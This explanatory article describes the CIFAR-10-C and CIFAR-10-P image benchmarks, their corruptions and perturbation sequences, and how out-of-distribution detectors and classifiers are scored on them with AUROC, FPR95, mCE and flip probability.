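# CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P as tests of out-of-distribution detection

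## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P in 2019 to measure how well classifiers (programs that assign each image to a class) handle altered images. They made both sets from the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs. CIFAR-10-C contains those images with damage such as noise, blur or fog, and CIFAR-10-P contains short sequences in which an image changes a little from frame to frame. Researchers now also use the two sets to test out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which should flag an input that comes from a different distribution than the training data.

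CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each belongs to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon, but a person can usually still tell a frog from a truck. Each pixel has three colour values, so a computer treats an image as a list of 3,072 numbers.

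A classifier for CIFAR-10 takes in the 3,072 numbers and outputs ten numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits f into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. A ResNet-18, a common network of modest size, gets about 95% of the clean test images right.

The ten probabilities always sum to 1, so the classifier assigns even a photograph of a teapot to one of the ten classes. A high probability does not guarantee that the image belongs to the chosen class. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

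### From an image to a decision

An OOD detector adds a second output to the classifier, a detector score S(x) for each input x, which should be higher the more likely x is to be OOD. If S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold, the detector flags x as OOD. Otherwise it accepts x as in-distribution (ID), meaning drawn from the same distribution as the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the ID images are the clean CIFAR-10 images. This decision rule comes from *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs about 40 detection methods under common conditions.

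*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to choose the threshold λ, which is to compute detector scores for ID images and set λ so that about 95% of them pass. This requires no OOD examples, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs will look like in use. It also fixes the false alarm rate, so any detector will flag roughly 500 of 10,000 clean images, and a better detector differs only in catching more OOD images.

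Several of the papers below use the negative of the detector score, so ID images get high values. Multiplying by −1 converts between the two and changes no decision, but the difference in sign can be confusing when reading formulas.

### Two kinds of shift

Many researchers use SVHN (Street View House Numbers) as an OOD test set for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its images are photographs of house numbers, such as a white 7 on a brick wall, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes fits these images, so every possible prediction is wrong. This is a semantic shift, meaning that the input shows a class that is absent from the training data.

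Blurring a picture of a frog from the CIFAR-10 test set changes its pixels, but "frog" is still the right answer. This is a covariate shift, in which the input looks different but still shows a known class. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P consist of covariate shifts, since every image in them began as a picture from one of the ten classes. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurred frog; Zhang and colleagues think it should not.

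The two shifts often occur together. The house numbers in SVHN differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in content, but also in colours and backgrounds, so a detector can separate the two sets without responding to the digits. Zhang and colleagues therefore split their OOD sets into two groups. The "far" group contains SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and scenes. The "near" group contains Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 shows a hundred other classes but comes from the same parent collection of web images as CIFAR-10, so the covariate shift between them is small. Most detectors in their tests did worse on the near group, so a good result on SVHN is weak evidence that a detector responds to new classes.

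### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten images, five clean CIFAR-10 photographs and five house numbers (the numbers are invented):

- Clean images (ID): 1, 2, 3, 4, 8
- House numbers (OOD): 5, 6, 7, 9, 10

The clean image at 8 might be an odd one, say a frog half hidden by a hand.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher detector score than a random ID input. Five of each make 25 pairs. The house-number images that score 5, 6 and 7 each outscore four of the clean images, which accounts for 12 pairs. Those that score 9 and 10 each outscore all five, which adds another 10. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88.

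The name comes from a second way to compute the same number, by lowering the threshold step by step and recording what the detector flags.

| Threshold | House numbers flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 9 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

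Plotting the middle column on the vertical axis against the right-hand column on the horizontal axis gives a staircase. It is 0.4 high over the first fifth of the width and 1 high over the rest, so the area under it is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.88.

A detector that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as more normal than ID ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable: above 0.9 is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 is good, 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, 0.6 to 0.7 is poor, and below 0.6 is a fail.

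FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold rather than across all of them. It is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. To interpret it, readers need to know whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs count as positive.

If OOD is the positive class, a true positive is a house number that the detector flags. There are only five house numbers, so the true positive rate moves in steps of 20 points and reaches 95% only when the detector flags all five. The highest threshold at which it does so is 5. At that threshold the detector also flags one of the five clean images, the one with a score of 8, so FPR95 is 1/5, or 20%.

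If ID is the positive class instead, a true positive is a clean image that the detector accepts. Accepting at least 95% of the clean images again means accepting all five, including the one that scores 8, so the threshold has to sit just above 8. The detector then also accepts the house numbers that score 5, 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%.

The same detector with the same ten scores therefore gets 20% or 60%, depending on which class counts as positive. The first figure is the share of clean images rejected when the detector catches nearly all the out-of-distribution ones, and the second is the share of out-of-distribution images accepted when it keeps nearly all the clean ones. A single strange clean image barely affects the first figure but greatly raises the second. AUROC is the same either way, because swapping the positive class reverses both the sign of the scores and the direction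 of every comparison, so the same 22 pairs are ranked correctly.

Papers differ on whether OOD or ID is the positive class. Zhang and colleagues use OOD. Sun and colleagues use ID, as do the original papers on the ODIN, energy and Mahalanobis detectors. FPR95 values computed under different conventions are not directly comparable.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in 100 is OOD, a detector that catches it but also flags 20% of the clean inputs raises about 20 false alarms for each correct detection, and its AUROC may still be fairly high.

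### The standard detectors

*TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) sorts detectors into two families. Model-centric detectors read the classifier's outputs or internal features. Data-centric detectors instead model the training images and flag inputs that are improbable under that model. If altering an image leaves the classifier's features and logits unchanged, a detector that reads only those will give the same score before and after, but a data-centric detector's score can still change.

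All but one of the detectors that follow read the classifier, and those that do can work on one that somebody has already trained.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the simplest detector. It takes the largest of the ten probabilities and assigns a higher detector score when that probability is lower. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline, and five years later *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to beat in all cases.

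ODIN adds two steps to this. It divides the logits by an often large "temperature" before the softmax, and it shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise that probability more for ID images, which widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used ODIN to cut FPR95 (ID as positive) from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pairing of CIFAR-10 with crops from Tiny ImageNet, but they had tuned the temperature and the size of the shift on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD set. Zhang and colleagues tuned on OOD images from classes that do not occur in the tests, and used a different network. ODIN did worse than plain MSP in their tests, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.88 on the near group. At least part of ODIN's original advantage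 seems to depend on the set-up.

Energy works on the logits directly: E = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), where higher energy means more likely OOD. The softmax throws away the overall size of the logits, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on plant-disease images, points out, and the energy keeps it. Suppose one image has a top logit of 10 and nine logits of 0, and another has a top logit of 5 and nine of −5. Both get a top probability of 0.9996, but their energies are −10 and −5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real case of this: a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 had energies of −11.19 and −7.11. (The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) has the direction backwards and assigns the lower energy to OOD inputs.)

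Liu and colleagues' results also show why it helps to look at both measures. On SVHN, replacing MSP with energy improved FPR95 (ID as positive) from 48% to 36% but slightly worsened AUROC, from 0.92 to 0.91.

The next three detectors use features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits (512 of them in a ResNet-18).

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector. It computes the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes. An input's score is the distance from its features z to the nearest class mean μ, measured as (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ). Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. The method assumes that each class's features follow a bell-shaped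 (Gaussian) distribution, but Sun and colleagues used a statistical test and found that the features they examined do not.

Their own k-nearest-neighbours detector (kNN) does not make that assumption. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance to the k-th closest training image as the detector score, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. On the same network, averaged over five OOD sets, it let through 29% of OOD images when 95% of ID images passed, against 38% for Mahalanobis. Results varied widely between sets. Mahalanobis let through only 9% of SVHN images, against 28% for kNN, but 84% of the scenes in Places365. A variant, kNN+, uses a network trained to place images of the same class close together in feature space.

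ViM (virtual-logit matching) uses both features and logits. The features of training images vary mostly along a limited number of directions. ViM measures the length of the part of a new input's feature vector that lies outside those directions, rescales it and appends it to the ten logits as an eleventh. The larger the eleventh logit is relative to the others, the higher the detector score. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ViM reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the far group and 0.89 on the near group.

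The data-centric score is likelihood under a generative model, which learns from the images without needing the classifier. Many such models can estimate a probability density p(x) for any input, and the detector score is −log p(x). This score has a poor record, although it seems the most direct way to test whether an input comes from the training distribution. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such densities are unreliable for OOD detection, and Kozyra and Reinert note that, for images, likelihood can fail to reflect whether the content is new. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* shows that ID and OOD data separate better when the likelihood is divided by that of a second model. Zhang and colleagues left generative detectors out of OpenOOD, saying that they generally do worse than classifier-based detectors and had not yet worked at the scale of ImageNet, which has over a million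 training images.

Kozyra and Reinert's detector, TASTE, belongs to both families. It combines a generative model's density gradient (the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the input) with the gradient of the classifier's output, so it responds mainly to image changes that also change the prediction.

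## What is in CIFAR-10-C, and what was it built to measure?

CIFAR-10-C contains 95 damaged versions of every CIFAR-10 test image, made by applying 19 types of damage, called corruptions, at five severities each. Fifteen of the corruptions form the benchmark. Researchers can use the other four to tune a method without using the 15.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced CIFAR-10-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* as a small companion to ImageNet-C for further experiments. ImageNet-C is a corrupted copy of the much larger ImageNet photographs, and the paper's results are mostly about it. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention "unknown unknowns", the problem that OOD detectors address, as a separate line of research, and the benchmark involves no detector.

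### The files

Each corruption has its own file of 50,000 images. The dataset record *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) states that the first 10,000 are the test images at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the same images at severity 5. Each block of 10,000 keeps the images in the same order, so the first test image is at position 0 for severity 1, position 10,000 for severity 2, and so on. All 19 image files share one label file.

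The table lists the 15 main corruptions and the real conditions they imitate. The last column gives the accuracy, averaged over the five severities, of a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images, as reported in *ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026). The network classifies 86.3% of clean images correctly, which is low for a ResNet-18, so the differences between rows matter more than the absolute values.

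| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Poor light | 62.4% |
| Noise | Shot noise | Light arriving in discrete particles | 68.1% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 61.9% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A camera out of focus | 75.3% |
| Blur | Glass blur | A frosted window | 52.3% |
| Blur | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | 67.4% |
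| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object | 70.1% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 72.7% |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on the lens | 71.3% |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 75.6% |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 84.2% |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's colour | 64.1% |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching of small regions | 75.3% |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | 72.5% |
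| Digital | JPEG | Lossy compression | 79.1% |

Glass blur lowers this network's accuracy by 34 percentage points, while brightness lowers it by two. The average accuracy over all 15 corruptions is 70.2%, which does not show most of that spread.

There are also four validation corruptions, one in each group. Speckle noise is stronger where the image is brighter, Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, spatter simulates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes the colours stronger or weaker.

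Researchers disagree on whether the benchmark has 15 corruptions or 19. *AugMix*, discussed below, uses 15, while *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) calls the full 19 the standard benchmark. The loader in pytorch-ood, a library for OOD detection, joins all 19 files when a user asks for "all" (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.cifar*). Anyone who tunes a detector on the four validation corruptions and then tests with that option is testing partly on the tuning data.

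### Five corruptions, step by step

The settings below come from YAMLE, a Python library that adapts the original corruption code and has separate values for images of 32 pixels or less. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the code clips results to that range.

| Setting | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation σ | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
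| Defocus blur: disc radius (pixels) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Defocus blur: smoothing of the disc (pixels) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fog: amount a | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fog: decay | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Contrast: factor k | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Elastic: largest shift of an anchor point (pixels) | 2.56 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| Elastic: strength of local displacement (pixels) | 0 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
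| Elastic: smoothing of local displacement (pixels) | 0 | 6.4 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.96 |

**Gaussian noise** adds a separate random number to each of the 3,072 values in the image, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

**Defocus blur** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a small disc around it. At severities 1 to 3, the disc covers only the pixel itself, and all the blur comes from a second step that smooths the disc's edge. At severity 1, the original pixel keeps about 84% of the weight. At severity 5, the disc covers a three-by-three block of pixels, and each gets a ninth of the weight.

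**Fog** lays a random cloud pattern over the image. To make the pattern, the code fills in a grid at finer and finer scales, adding smaller random variations each time. The decay is lower at high severities, which leaves more variation at the fine scales and makes the fog patchier. If g is the cloud's value at a pixel (between 0 and 1) and m is the brightest value in the image, the new pixel is (x + a·g) · m / (m + a). With m = 1 and severity 5, this is 0.4x + 0.6g, so the cloud has more weight than the photograph.

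**Contrast** pulls every value x towards the mean of its colour channel, replacing it with mean + k(x − mean). At severity 5, k is 0.15, so in a channel with mean 0.5, a bright value of 0.9 becomes 0.56 and a dark value of 0.1 becomes 0.44. The picture is still there, but its values span less than a sixth of their original range.

**Elastic transformation** distorts the image in two steps. The code first picks three anchor points around the centre, shifts them at random and warps the whole image to fit, which can shift, rotate, stretch or shear it. It then displaces each pixel by a random amount, smoothed so that neighbours move together. At severity 1 the second step has no effect. At severity 2 the smoothing is so wide that the random movements nearly cancel, and the second step typically moves pixels by well under a tenth of a pixel. At severity 5 the overall warp is at its weakest, but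 the second step typically moves pixels by about half a pixel. The severities therefore mix two kinds of change in different proportions, so a detector that responds more at severity 5 than at severity 1 may be responding to a different kind of change.

The same severity number represents different amounts of corruption in different datasets. The strongest Gaussian noise for CIFAR images, 0.10, falls between the first two levels for large images, 0.08 and 0.12. The strongest JPEG compression for CIFAR images uses a quality setting of 40, while the mildest for large images uses 25.

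Several corruptions are random, so running the code again gives different images. The project page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, states a strong preference for the stored images over new ones so that everyone tests on the same data. CIFAR-10-C stores plain pixel values, whereas ImageNet-C stores lightly compressed JPEGs, so even its Gaussian noise images contain slight compression damage.

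### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier f as

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

where x is an image drawn from the distribution D, y is its correct class, and c is a corruption drawn from the set C. This is the average accuracy on damaged images. The damage does not depend on the classifier.

Adversarial robustness is a worst-case measure. Here an attacker looks for the change δ that does the most harm to this particular classifier, subject to a limit b on its size:

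min_{‖δ‖<b} P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(x + δ) = y ).

A network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C can be very different from its accuracy under adversarial attack. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, set up public leaderboards for both. A WideResNet-28-10 (a wider relative of ResNet-18) with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.46% of those in CIFAR-10-C. When an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, its accuracy is 0%. The attack does more damage because the attacker chooses the direction of every change, while noise is random. The size of the changes does not explain the gap, since Gaussian noise at severity 1 already has a standard deviation of about 10/255.

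Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, helps on average across the corruptions, but it does not help with every one. On 1,000 images with fog at severity 5, they found that the ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22% and 39% correctly.

Corruption robustness is defined as an average that weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but nobody has those frequencies. The benchmark instead weights all 15 corruptions and all five severities equally, so frosted glass counts as much as a change in daylight.

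### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by comparing each classifier with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Let E_{s,c} be a classifier's error rate (the share of images it gets wrong) on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c} / Σₛ E_{s,c}^AlexNet,

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. The authors multiply it by 100, so AlexNet gets 100 and lower is better.

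A classifier can do well on this measure simply because it makes few errors to begin with. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the error rate on clean images and compares only the increase:

Relative CE_c = Σₛ (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σₛ (E_{s,c}^AlexNet − E_clean^AlexNet).

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, has a corruption error of 80 for Gaussian noise but a relative corruption error of 104. On clean ImageNet images, its error rate is 23.9% and AlexNet's is 43.5%. With Gaussian noise, averaged over the severities, AlexNet's error rate is 88.6%. ResNet-50's corruption error of 80 means that its error rate is 80% of AlexNet's, or about 70.9%. The noise therefore adds 47.0 points to ResNet-50's error rate and 45.1 points to AlexNet's, and 47.0/45.1, expressed as a percentage, gives the relative corruption error of 104.

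Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more. The authors concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" between the two networks.

That conclusion needs care, because the relative measure favours weak classifiers. AlexNet already gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, so it has less accuracy to lose. A classifier that guessed at random would have a relative corruption error of zero, since corruption could not make it worse. Other networks in the same paper improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with a clean error rate of 22.9%, had an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6.

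Papers on CIFAR-10-C usually skip the comparison with AlexNet and report the plain average error rate or the accuracy. Patel and colleagues call this plain average "mCE", the same name as the AlexNet version, and warn that the two are not comparable. Their ResNet-18 has an "mCE" of 29.8, which means that it gets 29.8% of the damaged images wrong.

*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, following earlier work on methods that adjust a network while it processes test images. Accuracy at severity 5 is normally lower than the average over all five severities, so a ranking should not mix the two.

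### The rule against training on the test corruptions

CIFAR-10-C tests how a classifier handles image corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on its 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do to say so clearly. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the 15, such as uniform noise.

Their reason is that robustness learned from one type of damage often fails to transfer. They cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur did poorly on others. A network trained on the test corruptions could be accurate on CIFAR-10-C and still fail on a new type of damage.

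Some training methods are hard to judge against the rule because common ways of altering training images overlap with the test corruptions. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a network that was trained with Gaussian noise and reached 85.04%, with a note that this noise is also in the test set.

### Accuracy from AugMix to 2026

The first large improvement on CIFAR-10-C came within a year, from *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a method that alters training images without using the test corruptions. It removes operations such as contrast and brightness changes from an existing collection and keeps others, such as rotation, translation and posterisation (reducing the number of colour levels).

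AugMix makes three copies of a training image and alters each with one to three randomly chosen operations. It averages the copies with random weights, then blends the result with the original. Mixing keeps the image recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can quickly ruin it.

The method also changes what the network learns from these images. For each original it makes two mixed versions, and the network produces class probabilities for all three: p₀, p₁ and p₂. The training loss is

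L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂).

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are all the same. It equals (KL[p₀‖M] + KL[p₁‖M] + KL[p₂‖M]) / 3, where M is the average of the three sets and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the network to give the same answer for all three versions.

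On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the average error rate of a ResNeXt-29 from 27.5% to 10.9%. Across four types of network, the mean error rate fell from 29.0% to 12.5%, and it fell for every corruption at every severity. Some other popular ways of altering training images did not help. For example, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, had a mean error rate of 30.3%.

On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10-C, NoisyMix and an ensemble of networks with 95% of their connections removed are tied at 92.78% accuracy. NoisyMix combines AugMix with added noise and other forms of mixing. It gets 96.73% on clean images, so it loses only about four points on the corrupted ones, compared with 21 for the ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2022, and it no longer shows the best published result.

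Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.54%. They added images from a generative model to the training set and redrew some of them in the style of paintings, which replaces the textures but largely keeps the shapes. The redrawn images scored much worse on a standard measure of image quality but were more useful for training. The paper averages over all the corruptions in some places and over the original 15 in others. Its 0.76-point lead over the leaderboard is small enough that the choice of average could matter.

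More recent papers do not always report higher accuracy, because many of them set a different task. Patel and colleagues allow no special alterations of the training images and change the network instead, adding a branch that responds to edges at fixed orientations. This raised their ResNet-18's accuracy from 70.2% to 76.0% with 63% fewer parameters, although accuracy on foggy images fell from 75.6% to 72.0%.

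Large pretrained models do not necessarily do better on these small images either. *Mint* (2025) adapts CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, while processing the test images. With the ViT-B/32 version and batches of ten images, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 71.0%, ranging from 54.0% for impulse noise to 86.4% for brightness.

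## What is in CIFAR-10-P, and what was it built to measure?

CIFAR-10-P consists of image sequences that Hendrycks and Dietterich built to measure whether a classifier keeps making the same prediction when an image changes only slightly. It is the smaller counterpart of ImageNet-P, as CIFAR-10-C is of ImageNet-C.

They call this property perturbation robustness and define it for a classifier f as

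E_{ε∼𝓔} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(ε(x)) = f(x) ) ],

where ε is a small change drawn from a set 𝓔 of perturbations. Corruption robustness compares the classifier's answer with the correct class y. Perturbation robustness compares it with f(x), the classifier's own answer on the unchanged image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say stability matters because erratic predictions make people trust a classifier less and can disrupt methods that use a classifier to adjust an image step by step. One such method is style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting.

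### How a sequence is made

In most sequences, each frame is a slightly changed copy of the previous one. In an ImageNet-P translation sequence, a clean photograph slides from right to left, one pixel per frame. In a brightness sequence, each frame is a little brighter than the last. The changes add up, but Hendrycks and Dietterich kept each one so small that repeating it "does not bring the image far out-of-distribution".

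In the noise sequences, by contrast, the first frame is the clean image, and every later frame is that same image with a tiny amount of fresh noise added. The noise therefore does not build up, and the noisy frames have no natural order.

There are ten main perturbations and four validation perturbations, which researchers can use for tuning.

| Perturbation | Kind | What changes | Use | Also in CIFAR-10-C? |
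|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | Geometric | The picture slides | Main | No |
| Rotate | Geometric | The picture turns | Main | No |
| Tilt | Geometric | The viewpoint shifts, as in a slight 3D rotation | Main | No |
| Scale | Geometric | The picture changes size | Main | No |
| Shear | Geometric | The picture slants | Validation | No |
| Gaussian noise | Noise | Random values added to the pixels | Main | Yes |
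| Shot noise | Noise | Noise like that of light arriving in particles | Main | Yes |
| Speckle noise | Noise | Noise that is stronger in bright areas | Validation | Yes |
| Motion blur | Blur | Smearing, as from a moving camera | Main | Yes |
| Zoom blur | Blur | Smearing, as from a camera rushing forward | Main | Yes |
| Gaussian blur | Blur | Each pixel mixed with its neighbours | Validation | Yes |
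| Snow | Weather | Falling snow | Main | Yes |
| Brightness | Weather | The light level | Main | Yes |
| Spatter | Weather | Rain or mud on the lens | Validation | Yes |

Only five of the 14 perturbations in CIFAR-10-P are geometric, meaning that they move the content of the picture around. The other nine also occur as corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, where they are usually stronger and do not form sequences. Noise, blur, snow and brightness make up 60% of the weight in an average over the ten main perturbations, so that average is weak evidence about geometric changes.

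### Frame count, step size and borders

ImageNet-P sequences have more than 30 frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich do not give the number of frames for CIFAR-10-P in the paper or the dataset record. They also do not state the step sizes, how far the last frame has moved, or what fills the gap left when an image shifts. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, describe the sequences as 30 frames long. But they also list fog as a perturbation, and the original set has no fog, so they may be describing their own sequences.

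The download size gives a rough check on the number of frames per sequence. A 32-by-32 colour image takes up 3,072 bytes, so one copy of the 10,000 test images takes up 30.72 MB. CIFAR-10-C consists of 95 such copies, or 2.92 GB, and its archive is 2.9 GB, so the files seem to be uncompressed. The CIFAR-10-P archive is 18.3 GB, enough for about 596 copies. Split evenly over 14 perturbations, that would be about 43 frames each, but Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply extra sequences with stronger noise. If each of the three noise types has two stronger versions, the archive holds 20 sequences per test image, averaging just under 30 frames. That fits the figure given by Mitra and colleagues but does not prove it.

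Step size matters more on small images. ImageNet classifiers commonly use images 224 pixels wide, so 30 steps of one pixel move the picture by 13% of its width. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same 30 steps would push all but two columns of pixels out of view, so CIFAR-10-P presumably moves the picture less.

If the code fills the empty strip at the border with black, an OOD detector could flag the late frames because of the black bar rather than the shift itself. Repeating or mirroring the edge pixels would leave a weaker clue. Anyone drawing conclusions about geometric changes should first look at the last frames of the stored sequences.

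### Flip probability

The main measure on these sequences is the flip probability, the share of frame comparisons in which the predicted class changes. Suppose there are m sequences of n frames each, and x_j⁽ⁱ⁾ is frame j of sequence i. For every perturbation except noise,

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ_{j=2…n} 1[ f(x_j⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(x_{j−1}⁽ⁱ⁾) ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Each frame is compared with the one before it. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead:

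FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ_{j=2…n} 1[ f(x_j⁽ⁱ⁾) ≠ f(x₁⁽ⁱ⁾) ].

Here is an invented run of predictions for a sequence of eight frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | frog | frog | cat | cat | cat | cat | frog | frog |

Eight frames give seven comparisons. If this is a brightness sequence, the prediction changes between frames 2 and 3 and again between frames 6 and 7, so the flip probability is 2/7, or 29%. If it is a noise sequence, the predictions for frames 3 to 6 differ from the prediction for the first frame, so the flip probability is 4/7, or 57%.

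*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) attributes the separate formula to noise frames being unrelated in time. Suppose noise changed the prediction to "cat" in all seven frames after the clean first one. Comparing neighbouring frames would count one flip in seven, whereas comparing each frame with the clean one would count all seven.

Neither formula uses the correct class. If the picture in the example shows a deer, the classifier is wrong on all eight frames, but the flip probability is the same. Researchers can therefore measure flip probability on unlabelled images. But a classifier that labels every image "frog" never flips and scores 0%, although it is right on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images. A low flip probability is therefore a good result only if accuracy is also high.

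The measure also doesn't depend on how confident the classifier is, except when a change in confidence changes the predicted class. If the probability of "frog" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, there is no flip, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can cause one. Hendrycks and Dietterich decided against using the probabilities directly because networks differ in how well their probabilities match their accuracy. Many OOD detectors use those probabilities or the logits behind them, so a detector's score can change a lot over a sequence even if the predicted class stays the same.

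For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by AlexNet's to get a flip rate. The average over the ten main perturbations is the mean flip rate, or mFR. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. For CIFAR-10-P, papers often report the plain average of the flip probabilities, called mFP. Values of mFR and mFP can't be compared directly because only mFR is measured relative to AlexNet.

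They also define a top-5 distance, which compares the five highest-ranked classes rather than just the first. The distance is zero if the two lists are identical. Swapping the first and second classes adds 2, and swapping the fifth and sixth adds 1. Dividing by AlexNet's value and averaging, as before, gives the mean top-5 distance, or mT5D.

### What ImageNet-P showed in 2019

The networks of the time were surprisingly unstable. On scale sequences, a ResNet-18's prediction changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times in 30 comparisons of the same object.

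| Perturbation | Compared with | AlexNet flip probability | ResNet-18 flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Clean frame | 23.7% | 17.5% |
| Shot noise | Clean frame | 30.1% | 21.9% |
| Motion blur | Previous frame | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Zoom blur | Previous frame | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Snow | Previous frame | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Brightness | Previous frame | 4.9% | 3.8% |
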